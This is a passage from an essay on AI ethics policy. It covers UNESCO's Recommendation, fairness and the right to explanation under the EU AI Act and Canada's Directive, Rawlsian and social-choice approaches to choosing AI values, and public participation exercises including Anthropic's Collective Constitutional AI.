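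Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation that had followed the process, welcomed the result in its response, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), but criticised earlier versions for leaving the relationship between ethics and human rights unclear. The governments' caution was justified, because if the villagers above the dam have a legal right to compensation, they should not have to win an argument about ethical theory before they are paid. But that caution also left the experts' more original ideas, which were not already in the law, with less authority.

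### Ubuntu and interconnectedness

The best evidence for the origin of the interconnectedness value is an exchange during the 2021 talks. The United Kingdom asked for the source of paragraph 23, on humans belonging to a greater whole, and the recorded answer was that Ubuntu philosophy inspired it. Ubuntu is a family of ethical ideas from southern Africa, according to which people become fully human through their relationships with others.

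UNESCO supports the answer by citing three African scholars. Moeketsi Letseka translates the central saying as "a human being is a human being because of other human beings". John Mbiti, a Kenyan philosopher whose name the record wrongly gives as "Samuel Mbithi", put it as "I am, because we are". Mogobe Ramose held that neither an individual nor a community can pursue its purposes without recognising how much they depend on each other.

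The wording of the May 2020 draft makes it unlikely that somebody found this source afterwards, even though the explanation came a year after the experts wrote the paragraph. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, wrote in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) that a person with ubuntu "belongs in a greater whole" and "is diminished when others are humiliated or diminished". In the May draft, each human being "belongs to a greater whole, which is diminished when others are diminished". The phrase is too unusual for this to be a coincidence. The background paper had no such passage, so the experts, whose chair worked in South Africa, must have added it themselves.

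The drafters changed Tutu's idea, though. For Tutu, the *person* is diminished when others suffer, so an official in the capital who breaks up the village becomes a lesser human being. In the May draft, the *whole* is diminished instead. By June 2021 the whole "thrives" when its parts can thrive, which a utilitarian or a liberal could accept without having heard of Ubuntu. Governments also replaced "humankind as a collective" with more individual concerns such as freedom. These changes made agreement easier and may have produced an overlapping consensus, but they removed most of what was distinctive about the original.

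Ubuntu does not explain the whole value. The September draft extended interconnectedness to "all living creatures", whereas the sayings in the record concern human beings, although the record also cites Ramose's essay on ecology and ubuntu. The experts had other relational ideas available. The UNESCO background paper noted that some societies do not see humans as separate from nature, giving the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has been a legal person since 2017. It also quoted COMEST's 2017 report on robots, which treated autonomy as including the interdependence of humans, animals and the environment.

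The word "harmony" may have come from China. The background paper and both 2020 drafts listed the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, published by a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng Yi, who led that work, was one of the 24 experts. By June 2021 the value no longer included the word "harmony". When governments moved the preamble's list of other initiatives to an annex, the annex did not include the Chinese principles, although it kept most of the entries listed near them.

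Some governments may have disliked a word that Chinese leaders had used as a political slogan, but no state gave that reason on record. It is also unclear when the word was removed. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) went to member states in March with a revised draft, so the word could have been cut either in that revision or during the talks.

### Traces of alignment

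Gabriel's summary was online about three months before the background paper, so the experts could have read it. The full article appeared while governments were still preparing their comments. The records contain no sign that anyone used the summary or the article.

The background paper's epigraph is an alignment question from John C. Havens of the IEEE's ethics initiative: "How will machines know what we value if we don't know it ourselves?" This is close to Gabriel's normative problem, but the paper then discusses which duties governments and companies should accept, and does not return to what a machine should be aligned with.

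Three relevant passages use the word "align" or a form of it. One, citing a 2018 strategy by the UN Secretary-General, requires technologies such as AI to be aligned with the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international law. Another says the principles, taken together, should "ensure alignment with the foundational values". The third quotes Jobin's survey of AI ethics codes, which mentions "aligning AI with human values" as one way to promote good. In the first two, alignment means little more than compliance. None of the three distinguishes instructions from intentions, or preferences from interests.

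The paper's list of sources includes the OpenAI Charter, DeepMind's ethics principles and the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is headed "Value Alignment". It does not include Gabriel or two better-known writers on the risks of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The paper does cite much other scholarship, including the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on responsibility and Mittelstadt's article on the limits of principles. Its omission of the alignment literature is therefore more significant than the same omission would be in a treaty, though the experts could have read works that are not on the list.

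The word "alignment" does not appear in the values and principles of the September 2020 draft or of either 2021 text, but one passage resembles the philosophers' work. UNESCO wants AI to improve people's quality of life, but leaves individuals and groups to define what that means, provided they violate nobody's rights or dignity. In Gabriel's terms, people decide what their interests are, with rights as a limit.

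The experts had written that passage by 7 September, before the journal article came out. They did not compare it with other possible targets. The EU expert group had made a similar choice in 2018 when it let users define their own well-being. A familiar liberal idea explains both texts well enough.

The Recommendation also differs from much alignment research in its view of the distant future. In its section on scope, the long-term concern is that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency" and so change how people understand themselves, a worry that fits Verbeek's philosophy of technology. Many alignment researchers would have worried first about a capable system pursuing goals nobody had chosen for it.

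### Use since 2021

The Recommendation committed UNESCO to developing two tools. A readiness assessment examines whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to apply the Recommendation, and an ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system. Russia had wanted both to be available only on request and argued that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job. Most governments disagreed, but the text offers the tools only to "interested" states.

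UNESCO published its readiness assessment and ethical impact assessment in 2023. Chile was among the first countries to complete a readiness assessment, and dozens of others have since started or finished one. A country could do well on this assessment and still have a ministry that sends secret offers to villagers. The ethical impact assessment is more useful for the dam because it should cover effects on ecosystems and communities as well as rights.

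In February 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Lenovo, also agreed with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation in their work. Courts cannot enforce it against these companies or against governments.

The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it attended the 2021 talks on the Recommendation only as an observer and had no vote. It rejoined in July 2023. Two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, and criticised UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the Recommendation cites as a guide for AI policy. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

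Leaving UNESCO will not free the United States from any legal duty, because the Recommendation never imposed one. The practical loss is mainly financial. The United States has been paying about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, and with less money UNESCO may find it harder to help poorer states with their assessments. Microsoft and Salesforce can keep their promises whatever their government does.

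## Fairness of outcomes, decisions and procedures

Nearly every policy text on AI calls for fairness, but the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse. *Equal treatment* means that a system's outputs should not be worse for some groups than for others without a good reason. *Procedural fairness* means that a person should be able to learn and contest the reasons for an authority's decision about them. A *fair process for choosing values* concerns how people decide what the system should aim at. Policy texts usually refer to equal treatment or procedural fairness, while Gabriel and other philosophers of alignment have been more interested in how to choose values.

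### Three complaints against one assistant

Suppose the benefits agency has its AI assistant read every claim for housing support as well as answer questions. The assistant recommends approval or refusal to an official, who nearly always agrees.

The agency could be procedurally unfair even if the assistant treated groups equally. For example, the assistant might wrongly refuse 5 per cent of eligible people in each group, whatever their age, sex or origin. A wrongly refused tenant would then get a letter with the word "refused", but no reasons and no address for an appeal.

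Fair procedures can also produce unfair outcomes. The agency might explain every refusal and hear appeals within a week, while the assistant wrongly refuses 12 per cent of eligible people with foreign names and 4 per cent of other eligible people. Appeals would correct some of these mistakes, but only for people with the time and confidence to appeal.

Even if the agency equalised its error rates and made appeals work, somebody would still have to decide which claims the assistant reads first. A minister's adviser might choose to start with the quickest ones to improve the monthly figures, and people with complicated lives would then wait longest. Nobody who depends on the agency would have had a say in that choice. A fair process would not guarantee a good rule, though, because even a well-run citizens' panel might vote to put foreigners at the back of the queue.

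Equal treatment is also hard to define, because different measures of it can conflict. For example, the assistant might assess 100 older and 100 younger claimants, with 80 of the older and 40 of the younger eligible. In both groups it approves 90 per cent of the eligible people and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the others. It therefore approves 74 older people, 2 of them by mistake, and 42 younger people, 6 of them by mistake. The error rates are equal, but about 3 per cent of the approvals for older people are mistaken, compared with 14 per cent for younger people. Alexandra Chouldechova, whose work on American criminal justice Gabriel cites, showed in 2017 that an imperfect system generally cannot equalise both measures when eligibility rates differ between groups. Somebody has to choose between the measures on grounds other than statistics.

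### The two halves of fairness in the EU guidelines

In its final guidelines of April 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguished substantive from procedural fairness. Substantive fairness requires a just distribution of benefits and costs, freedom from unfair bias and discrimination, and equal opportunity in access to education, goods, services and technology. Procedural fairness requires that people can contest decisions by AI systems and their operators, and get effective redress. The group says that, to do this, people must be able to identify who is accountable for a decision, and the decision-making process should be explicable.

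An agency would fail the substantive part of the fairness requirement if its assistant refused more people with foreign names, and the procedural part if the agency sent out refusals without explanation. The guidelines are less helpful for judging the adviser's choice, because claimants could use them to argue that the queue distributes burdens unjustly, but not that the adviser was the wrong person to decide.

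The substantive and procedural halves of fairness seem to have different origins. Floridi and colleagues, who supplied the expert group with most of its principles, wrote that justice in medical ethics typically concerns the distribution of resources, such as new treatments. They found the same concern in AI texts that called for "shared prosperity" or warned about biased data. This concern matches the substantive half well, but the procedural half, which includes appeals against decisions, seems to come from law. The guidelines also list the right to good administration in the EU's Charter, which entitles people to a hearing before an EU body acts against them and obliges the body to give reasons.

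Gabriel divides fairness differently from the EU group. He counts freedom from harmful bias as fairness of process, and who gains or loses from AI as fairness of outcome. Both belong to what the EU group calls substantive fairness, so "process" in his article does not refer to hearings and appeals.

### Article 86 and the right to an explanation

The AI Act makes part of procedural fairness a legal right. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current wording, under which a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision if:

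- the organisation using an AI system based the decision on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them about as much;
- the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, in its report on high-risk systems (FRA, 2025), also counts decisions on who receives public benefits among the sensitive uses of AI. A tenant whom the agency refused on the assistant's advice would therefore have a good claim to an explanation. The last condition is easy to meet, because it depends on what the tenant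 considers harmful.

Article 86 does not oblige the agency to reconsider its decision, so a challenge has to rely on other law, such as a national right of appeal. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC, which claims some credit for the article, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A tenant who learns that the assistant misread a payslip, for example, has a reason to appeal.

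Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). But in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 covers only those systems, so it may be of little use until those duties apply.

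The idea behind article 86 of the AI Act is much older than the Act. A 1978 French law let people know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive also regulated automated decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) widened the protection, according to *EU AI Act and GDPR* by Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, notes that article 86 entered the Act "relatively quietly" while people argued about bans and generative AI. This may be because legislators saw it as an extension of an existing right.

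Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends the right to an explanation beyond the GDPR's rule, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency could try to escape the GDPR's rule by having an official sign each recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Article 86 avoids most of the difficulty because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output. *When is a decision automated*, an article on migration and asylum, argues that the legal categories in both laws still fit badly where systems assist officials. The criticism is more convincing for a tool that only summarises a file, since an official could plausibly deny that the decision rested on the summary.

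### Canada's Directive and administrative law

Canada's rules for its own departments link procedural fairness to administrative law more explicitly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect on 1 April 2019, a week before the EU group presented its final guidelines. Its preamble commits the government to using AI in ways compatible with "core principles of administrative law", including procedural fairness. Under the directive's definition of procedural fairness, the law requires more of it for decisions that matter more to people's rights and interests.

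Judges developed both ideas in cases unrelated to AI. In 1863 an English court found against a London board of works that had demolished a man's half-built house without hearing from him first, although the statute did not mention a hearing. In 1999 Canada's Supreme Court ruled on the case of Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman facing deportation. It held that the duty of fairness depends partly on how important the decision is to the person it affects, and that officials owed her written reasons.

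The Directive applies this sliding scale to software. Before using a system, a department must publish an impact assessment that places the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact to irreversible harm. At the lowest level, the department can publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain to each client who is refused a benefit why they were refused, and at the top levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell clients about any recourse they have.

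The Directive also promotes equal treatment by requiring departments to test data and models for unintended bias before launch. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had found that the earlier rules left out bias in models and that the term "meaningful explanation" was unclear. In November 2024, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed tests for breaches of human rights, and recourse that is "timely, effective, and easy to access".

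Whether these duties cover the agency's assistant depends on which of its two jobs it is doing. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that recommend approving or refusing benefits, and even those that summarise a client's file for an official. It excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites. An assistant that talks a tenant out of applying does more than that, but it probably still falls outside the Directive because it does not contribute to a decision on a claim. Article 86 and the remedies in the Council of Europe's convention have the same gap. The guide also exempts the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit to millions of families.

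### Choosing principles behind a veil

Neither article 86 nor the Directive specifies who should have chosen the order of the queue. The veil of ignorance, one of Gabriel's three proposals for finding an AI system's principles, is a method for making such choices. John Rawls, however, devised it for the institutions of a state.

Rawls starts from the premise that people are free and equal, so being richer or surer of one's religion does not by itself entitle anyone to impose a rule on others. He also assumes that people who know their own position will be tempted to favour rules that suit it. He therefore imagines them choosing principles without that knowledge. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes the parties as knowing general facts about economics, psychology and society, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, generation, religion or idea of a good life. Because they cannot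 tailor a rule to their own interests, they have to judge it on general grounds. Rawls concludes that the principles they would choose are fair because they would choose them under fair conditions.

Gabriel asks what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know their own position in society. He thinks they would want it to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would want opportunities for human control. He expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a public service. Because they would not know whether they were rich or poor, they might also oppose large gaps between AI's winners and losers. In a strong version of this idea, AI must bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, so it would not count as aligned unless it helped the world's poorest people. Most existing AI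 products would fail that test, including many harmless ones, so the test seems better suited to economic policy than to the design of a single system.

Even the preference for the worst-off is controversial. Suppose three-quarters of the agency's claims are simple and take four weeks, and the rest are complicated and take twenty. The assistant can cut the simple ones to one week or the complicated ones to fifteen. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that people behind the veil would give themselves an equal chance of being anyone. They would then start with the simple claims, which saves an average of 2.25 weeks per claimant instead of 1.25. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcome, which means starting with the complicated claims, since nobody would then wait more than fifteen weeks. The veil rules out the adviser's concern for the monthly figures, but it does not by itself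 settle whether Harsanyi or Rawls is right.

Nobody actually agrees to anything behind the veil of ignorance, so the agreement is only hypothetical, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning what it was worth, a court should not force them to sell it at that price on Wednesday. By the same reasoning, the agency cannot justify the queue to a tenant in the eighteenth week of waiting by saying that they would have accepted it if they had known less about their own life.

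Rawls's defenders reply that the argument does not rely on consent. *Justice After Identity* calls the original position, Rawls's name for the choice behind the veil, a "normative construction", meaning a way to work out which principles are fair. This answers Dworkin, but it also means that the veil can give the agency a reason to think its rule is fair without giving it the authority to impose the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly holds that AI used to exercise power over people needs standards that are legitimate as well as fair. By 2024 Gabriel and colleagues also wanted people to actively endorse an assistant's principles, which requires real agreement.

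A system may still fail to follow a principle that people chose fairly. During training, annotators often pick which of two answers better fits a set of principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that annotators have considerable unexamined freedom when those principles conflict. If the public chose both speed and care for the agency's assistant, the annotators would in effect decide how much care to give up for speed. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* adds that agreement on a procedure does not prevent failures with other causes, such as missing information.

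### The tree-harvesting experiments

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, studied how real people choose behind a veil. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many trees and others few. The participant chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible by helping in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others already knew. In most versions they believed that the other three players were human, but all three were bots.

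The odds ratios below compare the two conditions. A ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of those who knew their field made that choice, about 72 per cent would do so behind the veil.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
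| 3. Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4. Participants know the others are bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

The second and third studies give the best estimates because they were much larger and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The effect they found is substantial, though well short of unanimity. Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the result of study 5 does not support this.

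Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choice of principle. After the game, they gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would now choose. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest, about three in ten of whom kept their choice in either condition.

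The researchers attribute the effect to thoughts of fairness. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and political views for less. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Study 4 also raises a doubt, because participants favoured the disadvantaged even when they knew that the only others they could help were bots.

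Weidinger and colleagues take Study 5 to suggest that people need a verbal description of a principle before they reason morally about it. Alternatively, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have hinted at the right answer, so the effect faded without it. The study was also small, so it could have missed a real effect.

The experiments are far from providing a method for governing AI. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50. They chose between only two principles and were not offered the mixture that people had favoured in earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which guarantees a minimum for the worst-off and maximises the total above it. That option resembles the minimum standard that human rights could provide. The researchers recommend testing this mixture, and running experiments in other countries and with more realistic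 uses of AI.

A more basic limit is that the veil hid only the participant's field. Gabriel's proposal also hides people's moral and religious beliefs, because disagreement about them makes it difficult to choose an AI system's principles. An experimenter cannot make participants forget those beliefs. *Justice After Identity* makes the same point about wealth, because a rich respondent "still possesses a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person". It suggests that a language model, which has no fixed place in society, might in principle come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser. But a model learns from what particular people wrote and from its developer's training, so the principles it chose for AI could simply reflect the developer's own views.

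### Choosing values in the policy texts

None of the main policy texts mentions Rawls or a veil of ignorance, and none defines fairness as a fair way to choose an AI system's values. A few contain a similar idea under other headings.

| Policy text | Equal treatment | Procedural fairness | Closest passage on choosing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Fairness and non-discrimination | People can challenge outputs (under transparency) | None |
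| EU expert group's guidelines | Substantive half of fairness | Procedural half of fairness | Deliberation when principles conflict |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Non-discrimination and shared benefits | Remedies for biased decisions | Deliberation when values conflict |
| Framework Convention | Equality and non-discrimination | Complaints and remedies | Public discussion of important questions |
| AI Act | Checks for bias in data | Article 86 | None |
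| Canada's Directive | Bias tests before launch | Notice, explanation and recourse | None |

The EU guidelines come closest. They call for "methods of accountable deliberation" to deal with conflicts between principles, and base this on the EU's commitment to democratic engagement, due process and open political participation. The expert group did not explain what would make such deliberation fair to people with different moral views, which is the problem that Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to solve. The group published the guidelines nine months before the summary of Gabriel's article appeared, so it more probably drew on ordinary democratic theory than on his work.

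Governments could answer that they already have a fair process for choosing values, because voters elect the legislature that makes the law. That is a good answer for who qualifies for housing support, but it works less well for the many smaller choices that officials and developers make when they set up a system. The adviser who put the quickest claims first would probably not have breached any of the six texts.

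## Public participation in choosing values

A benefits agency that wanted a better rule for its queue than the one the minister's adviser picked could bring in the public. It could do this in four ways, which run from the least power over the result to the most:

- *being informed*: the agency publishes the order in which its AI assistant reads claims;
- *being consulted*: the agency invites comments on a proposed order, and is free to ignore them;
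- *deliberating*: a group of people hear evidence, argue with one another and try to agree on a recommendation;
- *deciding*: the agency must adopt the order that people choose.

The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein, who ranked forms of participation on a "ladder" in 1969, classed informing and consulting as tokenism when they are all that people get. Her ladder measures how much power people have, but not how much thought they put in. Voters in a referendum have the power to decide even if they have discussed nothing, and a citizens' panel can deliberate for days without having any power. In *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA*, Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues (2021) distinguish consultation from deliberation by its purpose. A consultation collects opinions, whereas people who deliberate exchange arguments to reach a joint decision and may change their minds along the way.

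What people take part in also matters. Helping to write a policy text influences the duties of governments and companies but may never affect how any particular system behaves, whereas helping to choose a system's values can change its behaviour directly, without a change in the law. People who took part in writing the Montréal Declaration (2018) produced a principle about taking part in the design of systems. It states that where a public AI system has a significant impact on citizens' lives, they should have "the opportunity and skills to deliberate" on its objectives and the limits of its use. Under that principle, the agency should let claimants discuss the queue, though it could still overrule them.

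### The Montreal workshops

Work on the Montréal Declaration began on 3 November 2017, according to the Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. The university was in charge, with support from Quebec's public research fund, so the declaration is not strictly a policy text. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a professor of philosophy, directed the work with Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, according to the declaration's *Co-construction activities*.

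Dilhac described the process to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. From February 2018 the organisers held more than 20 public events over eight months, mainly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels. Over 500 people attended in person, and others commented online. The organisers gave them scenarios set in the near future and asked what ethical problems they saw. The process was deliberative, although the participants included experts and representatives of interested organisations as well as ordinary citizens.

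According to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, workshop participants discussed a preliminary text with seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The final declaration has ten principles. It adds solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability, replaces justice with equity, and no longer lists knowledge separately. The published accounts do not show which additions came from citizens and which from the academics who ran the project. The European Group on Ethics had listed "justice, equity, and solidarity" in March 2018, so Dilhac was not quite right when he told the committee that other documents had no principle of solidarity.

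The additions may have come too late to influence the EU's expert group. In the survey behind the group's principles, Floridi and colleagues quote the Montreal Declaration's goal as well-being for "all sentient creatures", but the final version has "all sentient beings". They probably used the preliminary version, which the organisers wrote before the workshops.

### Fifty thousand comments for UNESCO

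In the summer of 2020, UNESCO consulted the public on its experts' first draft of the Recommendation. It received more than 800 responses online. Over 500 people joined 11 regional meetings, according to a speaker in the IGF's *OF21 Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). Partner organisations also ran deliberation workshops. UNESCO says about 500 people attended these, but Noiseau and colleagues, who organised them, count 611 people from 54 countries.

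The workshops used the Montreal method, according to the Montréal Declaration's web page *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI*, and Dilhac was one of the organisers. Groups of eight to ten people discussed an imagined use of AI for almost three hours. They then judged whether UNESCO's recommendations on the subject were relevant, sufficient and practical. Only 287 people took part in this format, in 37 workshops. The other 324, more than half of the participants, joined 11 shorter sessions that were a cross between a webinar and a deliberation. Noiseau and colleagues admit that these sessions let people express opinions but did not fully allow them to rethink their views or decide together. These participants were therefore closer to being consulted than to deliberating.

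Noiseau and colleagues believe that the workshops contributed to the second draft. They point to its stronger emphasis on inequalities of power between countries, local context, people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, and the emotional and relational effects of AI. They also point to its new recommendations about information and communication. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* also reports that the draft "evolved substantively" after the consultation. Both accounts come from organisers, and neither traces a specific sentence to a specific comment.

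The 24 experts also had only about three weeks, from mid-August to 4 September, to review the more than 50,000 comments UNESCO received. Divided equally, that would have been over 2,000 comments each. Staff presumably summarised most of them, so the experts would have depended heavily on the summaries.

At the 2021 talks, observers could speak, but only the plenary of member states could take decisions, so governments could rewrite whatever the workshops had added. One observer, a teachers' organisation, asked states to support teachers directly in using AI. Governments weakened some of the language on information. UNESCO records that they agreed to stop describing access to information, or being told about algorithmic processing, as a right.

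### Comments on the EU texts

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI invited comments on its draft ethics guidelines from 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019, and over 500 people and organisations replied. This was only a consultation, but it had clearer results than UNESCO's. Besides the changes on trade-offs and on law and ethics, it widened the guidelines' scope. Commenters objected to the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe". They wanted the guidelines to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it was built, and Smuha reports that the group agreed.

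Commenters disagreed on some subjects. Some wanted more about artificial general intelligence and others wanted it removed, and some found the draft's tone too pessimistic while others found it too optimistic. The experts had to settle these points themselves. To its credit, the group published a summary of the comments and how it had dealt with them, so commenters could find out why their suggestions had been rejected.

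Some of the comments came from people close to alignment research. In its *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge recommended learning from cybersecurity, exploring different degrees of openness and promoting a culture of responsibility. These suggestions concern how developers work, not which target a system should have.

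The EU later consulted on the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its list of banned practices. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) found that industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI made up 47.2 per cent of respondents. Citizens made up 5.74 per cent, or about 22 of 383. The United States accounted for 25 replies, while Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta had none.

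The form explains part of this. It had 88 questions, some about the meaning of words such as "inference" and "adaptiveness", and few people would answer those in their spare time. It may also be reasonable to ask companies about technical definitions. But the form also covered emotion recognition and social scoring, and on those subjects the people a system watches or scores have at least as much to contribute as the people who sell it.

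### Three groups and a queue

Even if everyone took part, somebody would still have to combine their views. Gabriel describes two ways to do this under social choice, his third route to fair principles. In one, an AI system continually collects people's ethical preferences and adds them up to reach each decision. In the other, people discuss and vote on the system's main principles, and developers or the system itself work out the details.

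The agency's queue illustrates the problem with adding up preferences. Suppose the agency asks 100 pensioners, 100 renters and 100 parents, all claimants, whether the assistant should first read claims from people who have waited longest, people facing eviction, or families with children. The pensioners think first come, first served is fairest. The renters fear losing their homes and have only just applied. The parents have secure tenancies but have been waiting for months.

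| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pensioners | Longest wait | Eviction | Children |
| 100 renters | Eviction | Children | Longest wait |
| 100 parents | Children | Longest wait | Eviction |

The agency holds a vote on each pair of options. Longest wait beats eviction by 200 votes to 100, because the pensioners and the parents prefer it. Eviction beats children by 200 to 100, with the votes of the pensioners and the renters. Yet children beats longest wait by 200 to 100, with the votes of the renters and the parents. Every option loses to another, although each claimant's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

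The cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. Suppose the agency holds two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. The option left out of the first round always wins. For example, if the first round is eviction against children, longest wait wins the second. An adviser who knew the rankings could therefore get any of the three options chosen and truthfully announce that a majority had voted for it in the final round.

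Other voting methods also have this kind of problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. Second, the collective ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no single person's preferences may always determine the collective ranking.

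The example shows that there may be no such thing as "what the public wants" for the agency to discover, but it does not show that consulting people is useless. Cycles arise only from particular patterns of disagreement. They cannot arise, for example, if everyone places the options on the same scale, such as from cheap to expensive, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties). Suppose the agency had included the adviser's rule, quickest claims first, and all three groups had put it last. Any sensible method would then reject it. The agency can therefore learn from a consultation that everyone dislikes a rule, even if it cannot find a winner among the others.

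Discussion can also change people's rankings. The parents might move eviction up after hearing from someone who had lost a home, or the three groups might agree to reserve part of each day for each kind of claim. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that people's rankings tended to come closer to fitting a single scale after organised deliberation, which makes cycles less likely. The agency would still need to settle the voting method before anybody knew which option it favoured.

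Gabriel is wary of systems that continually add up people's preferences. Besides the impossibility results, people often contradict themselves or change their answers when a question is reworded, and adding up satisfied preferences ignores who gains and who loses. He is more hopeful about voting on principles, because a vote can show that people actively endorse a rule as well as that it is justified. But he leaves open where such a vote would take place and whether it should represent individuals or states. That choice matters a great deal, since a body that represents states can give India and Tuvalu one vote each, as UNESCO's General Conference does.

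### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, tried something close to a vote on principles. Anthropic already trained its models with a constitution its own staff had written. In its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of developers set most models' values and that the public had little chance to contribute. According to CIP, it had begun running "alignment assemblies" earlier that year to find out how public input could shape AI.

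Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, turned those with broad support into a constitution, and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of listing bad behaviour.

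*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on a constitution drawn from public input with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at ordinary tasks. This suggests that a developer can let outsiders write the rules without making the product worse. Tests of bias cannot show whether the public's values are better.

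Polis avoids the cycle in the queue example because participants vote on each statement separately instead of ranking them. However, they can approve rules that conflict. A majority of claimants might well support each of "help people facing eviction first" and "help families first", and the assistant would still have to choose when a family and a person facing eviction were both waiting. Participants also cannot reply to one another on Polis, so the exercise involved much less deliberation than the Montreal workshops did.

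The participants' votes determined most of the content of the experimental model's constitution, subject to the researchers' editing, but participants were only consulted on the models that Anthropic sells. In March 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Taiwan and the assemblies of 2025 and 2026

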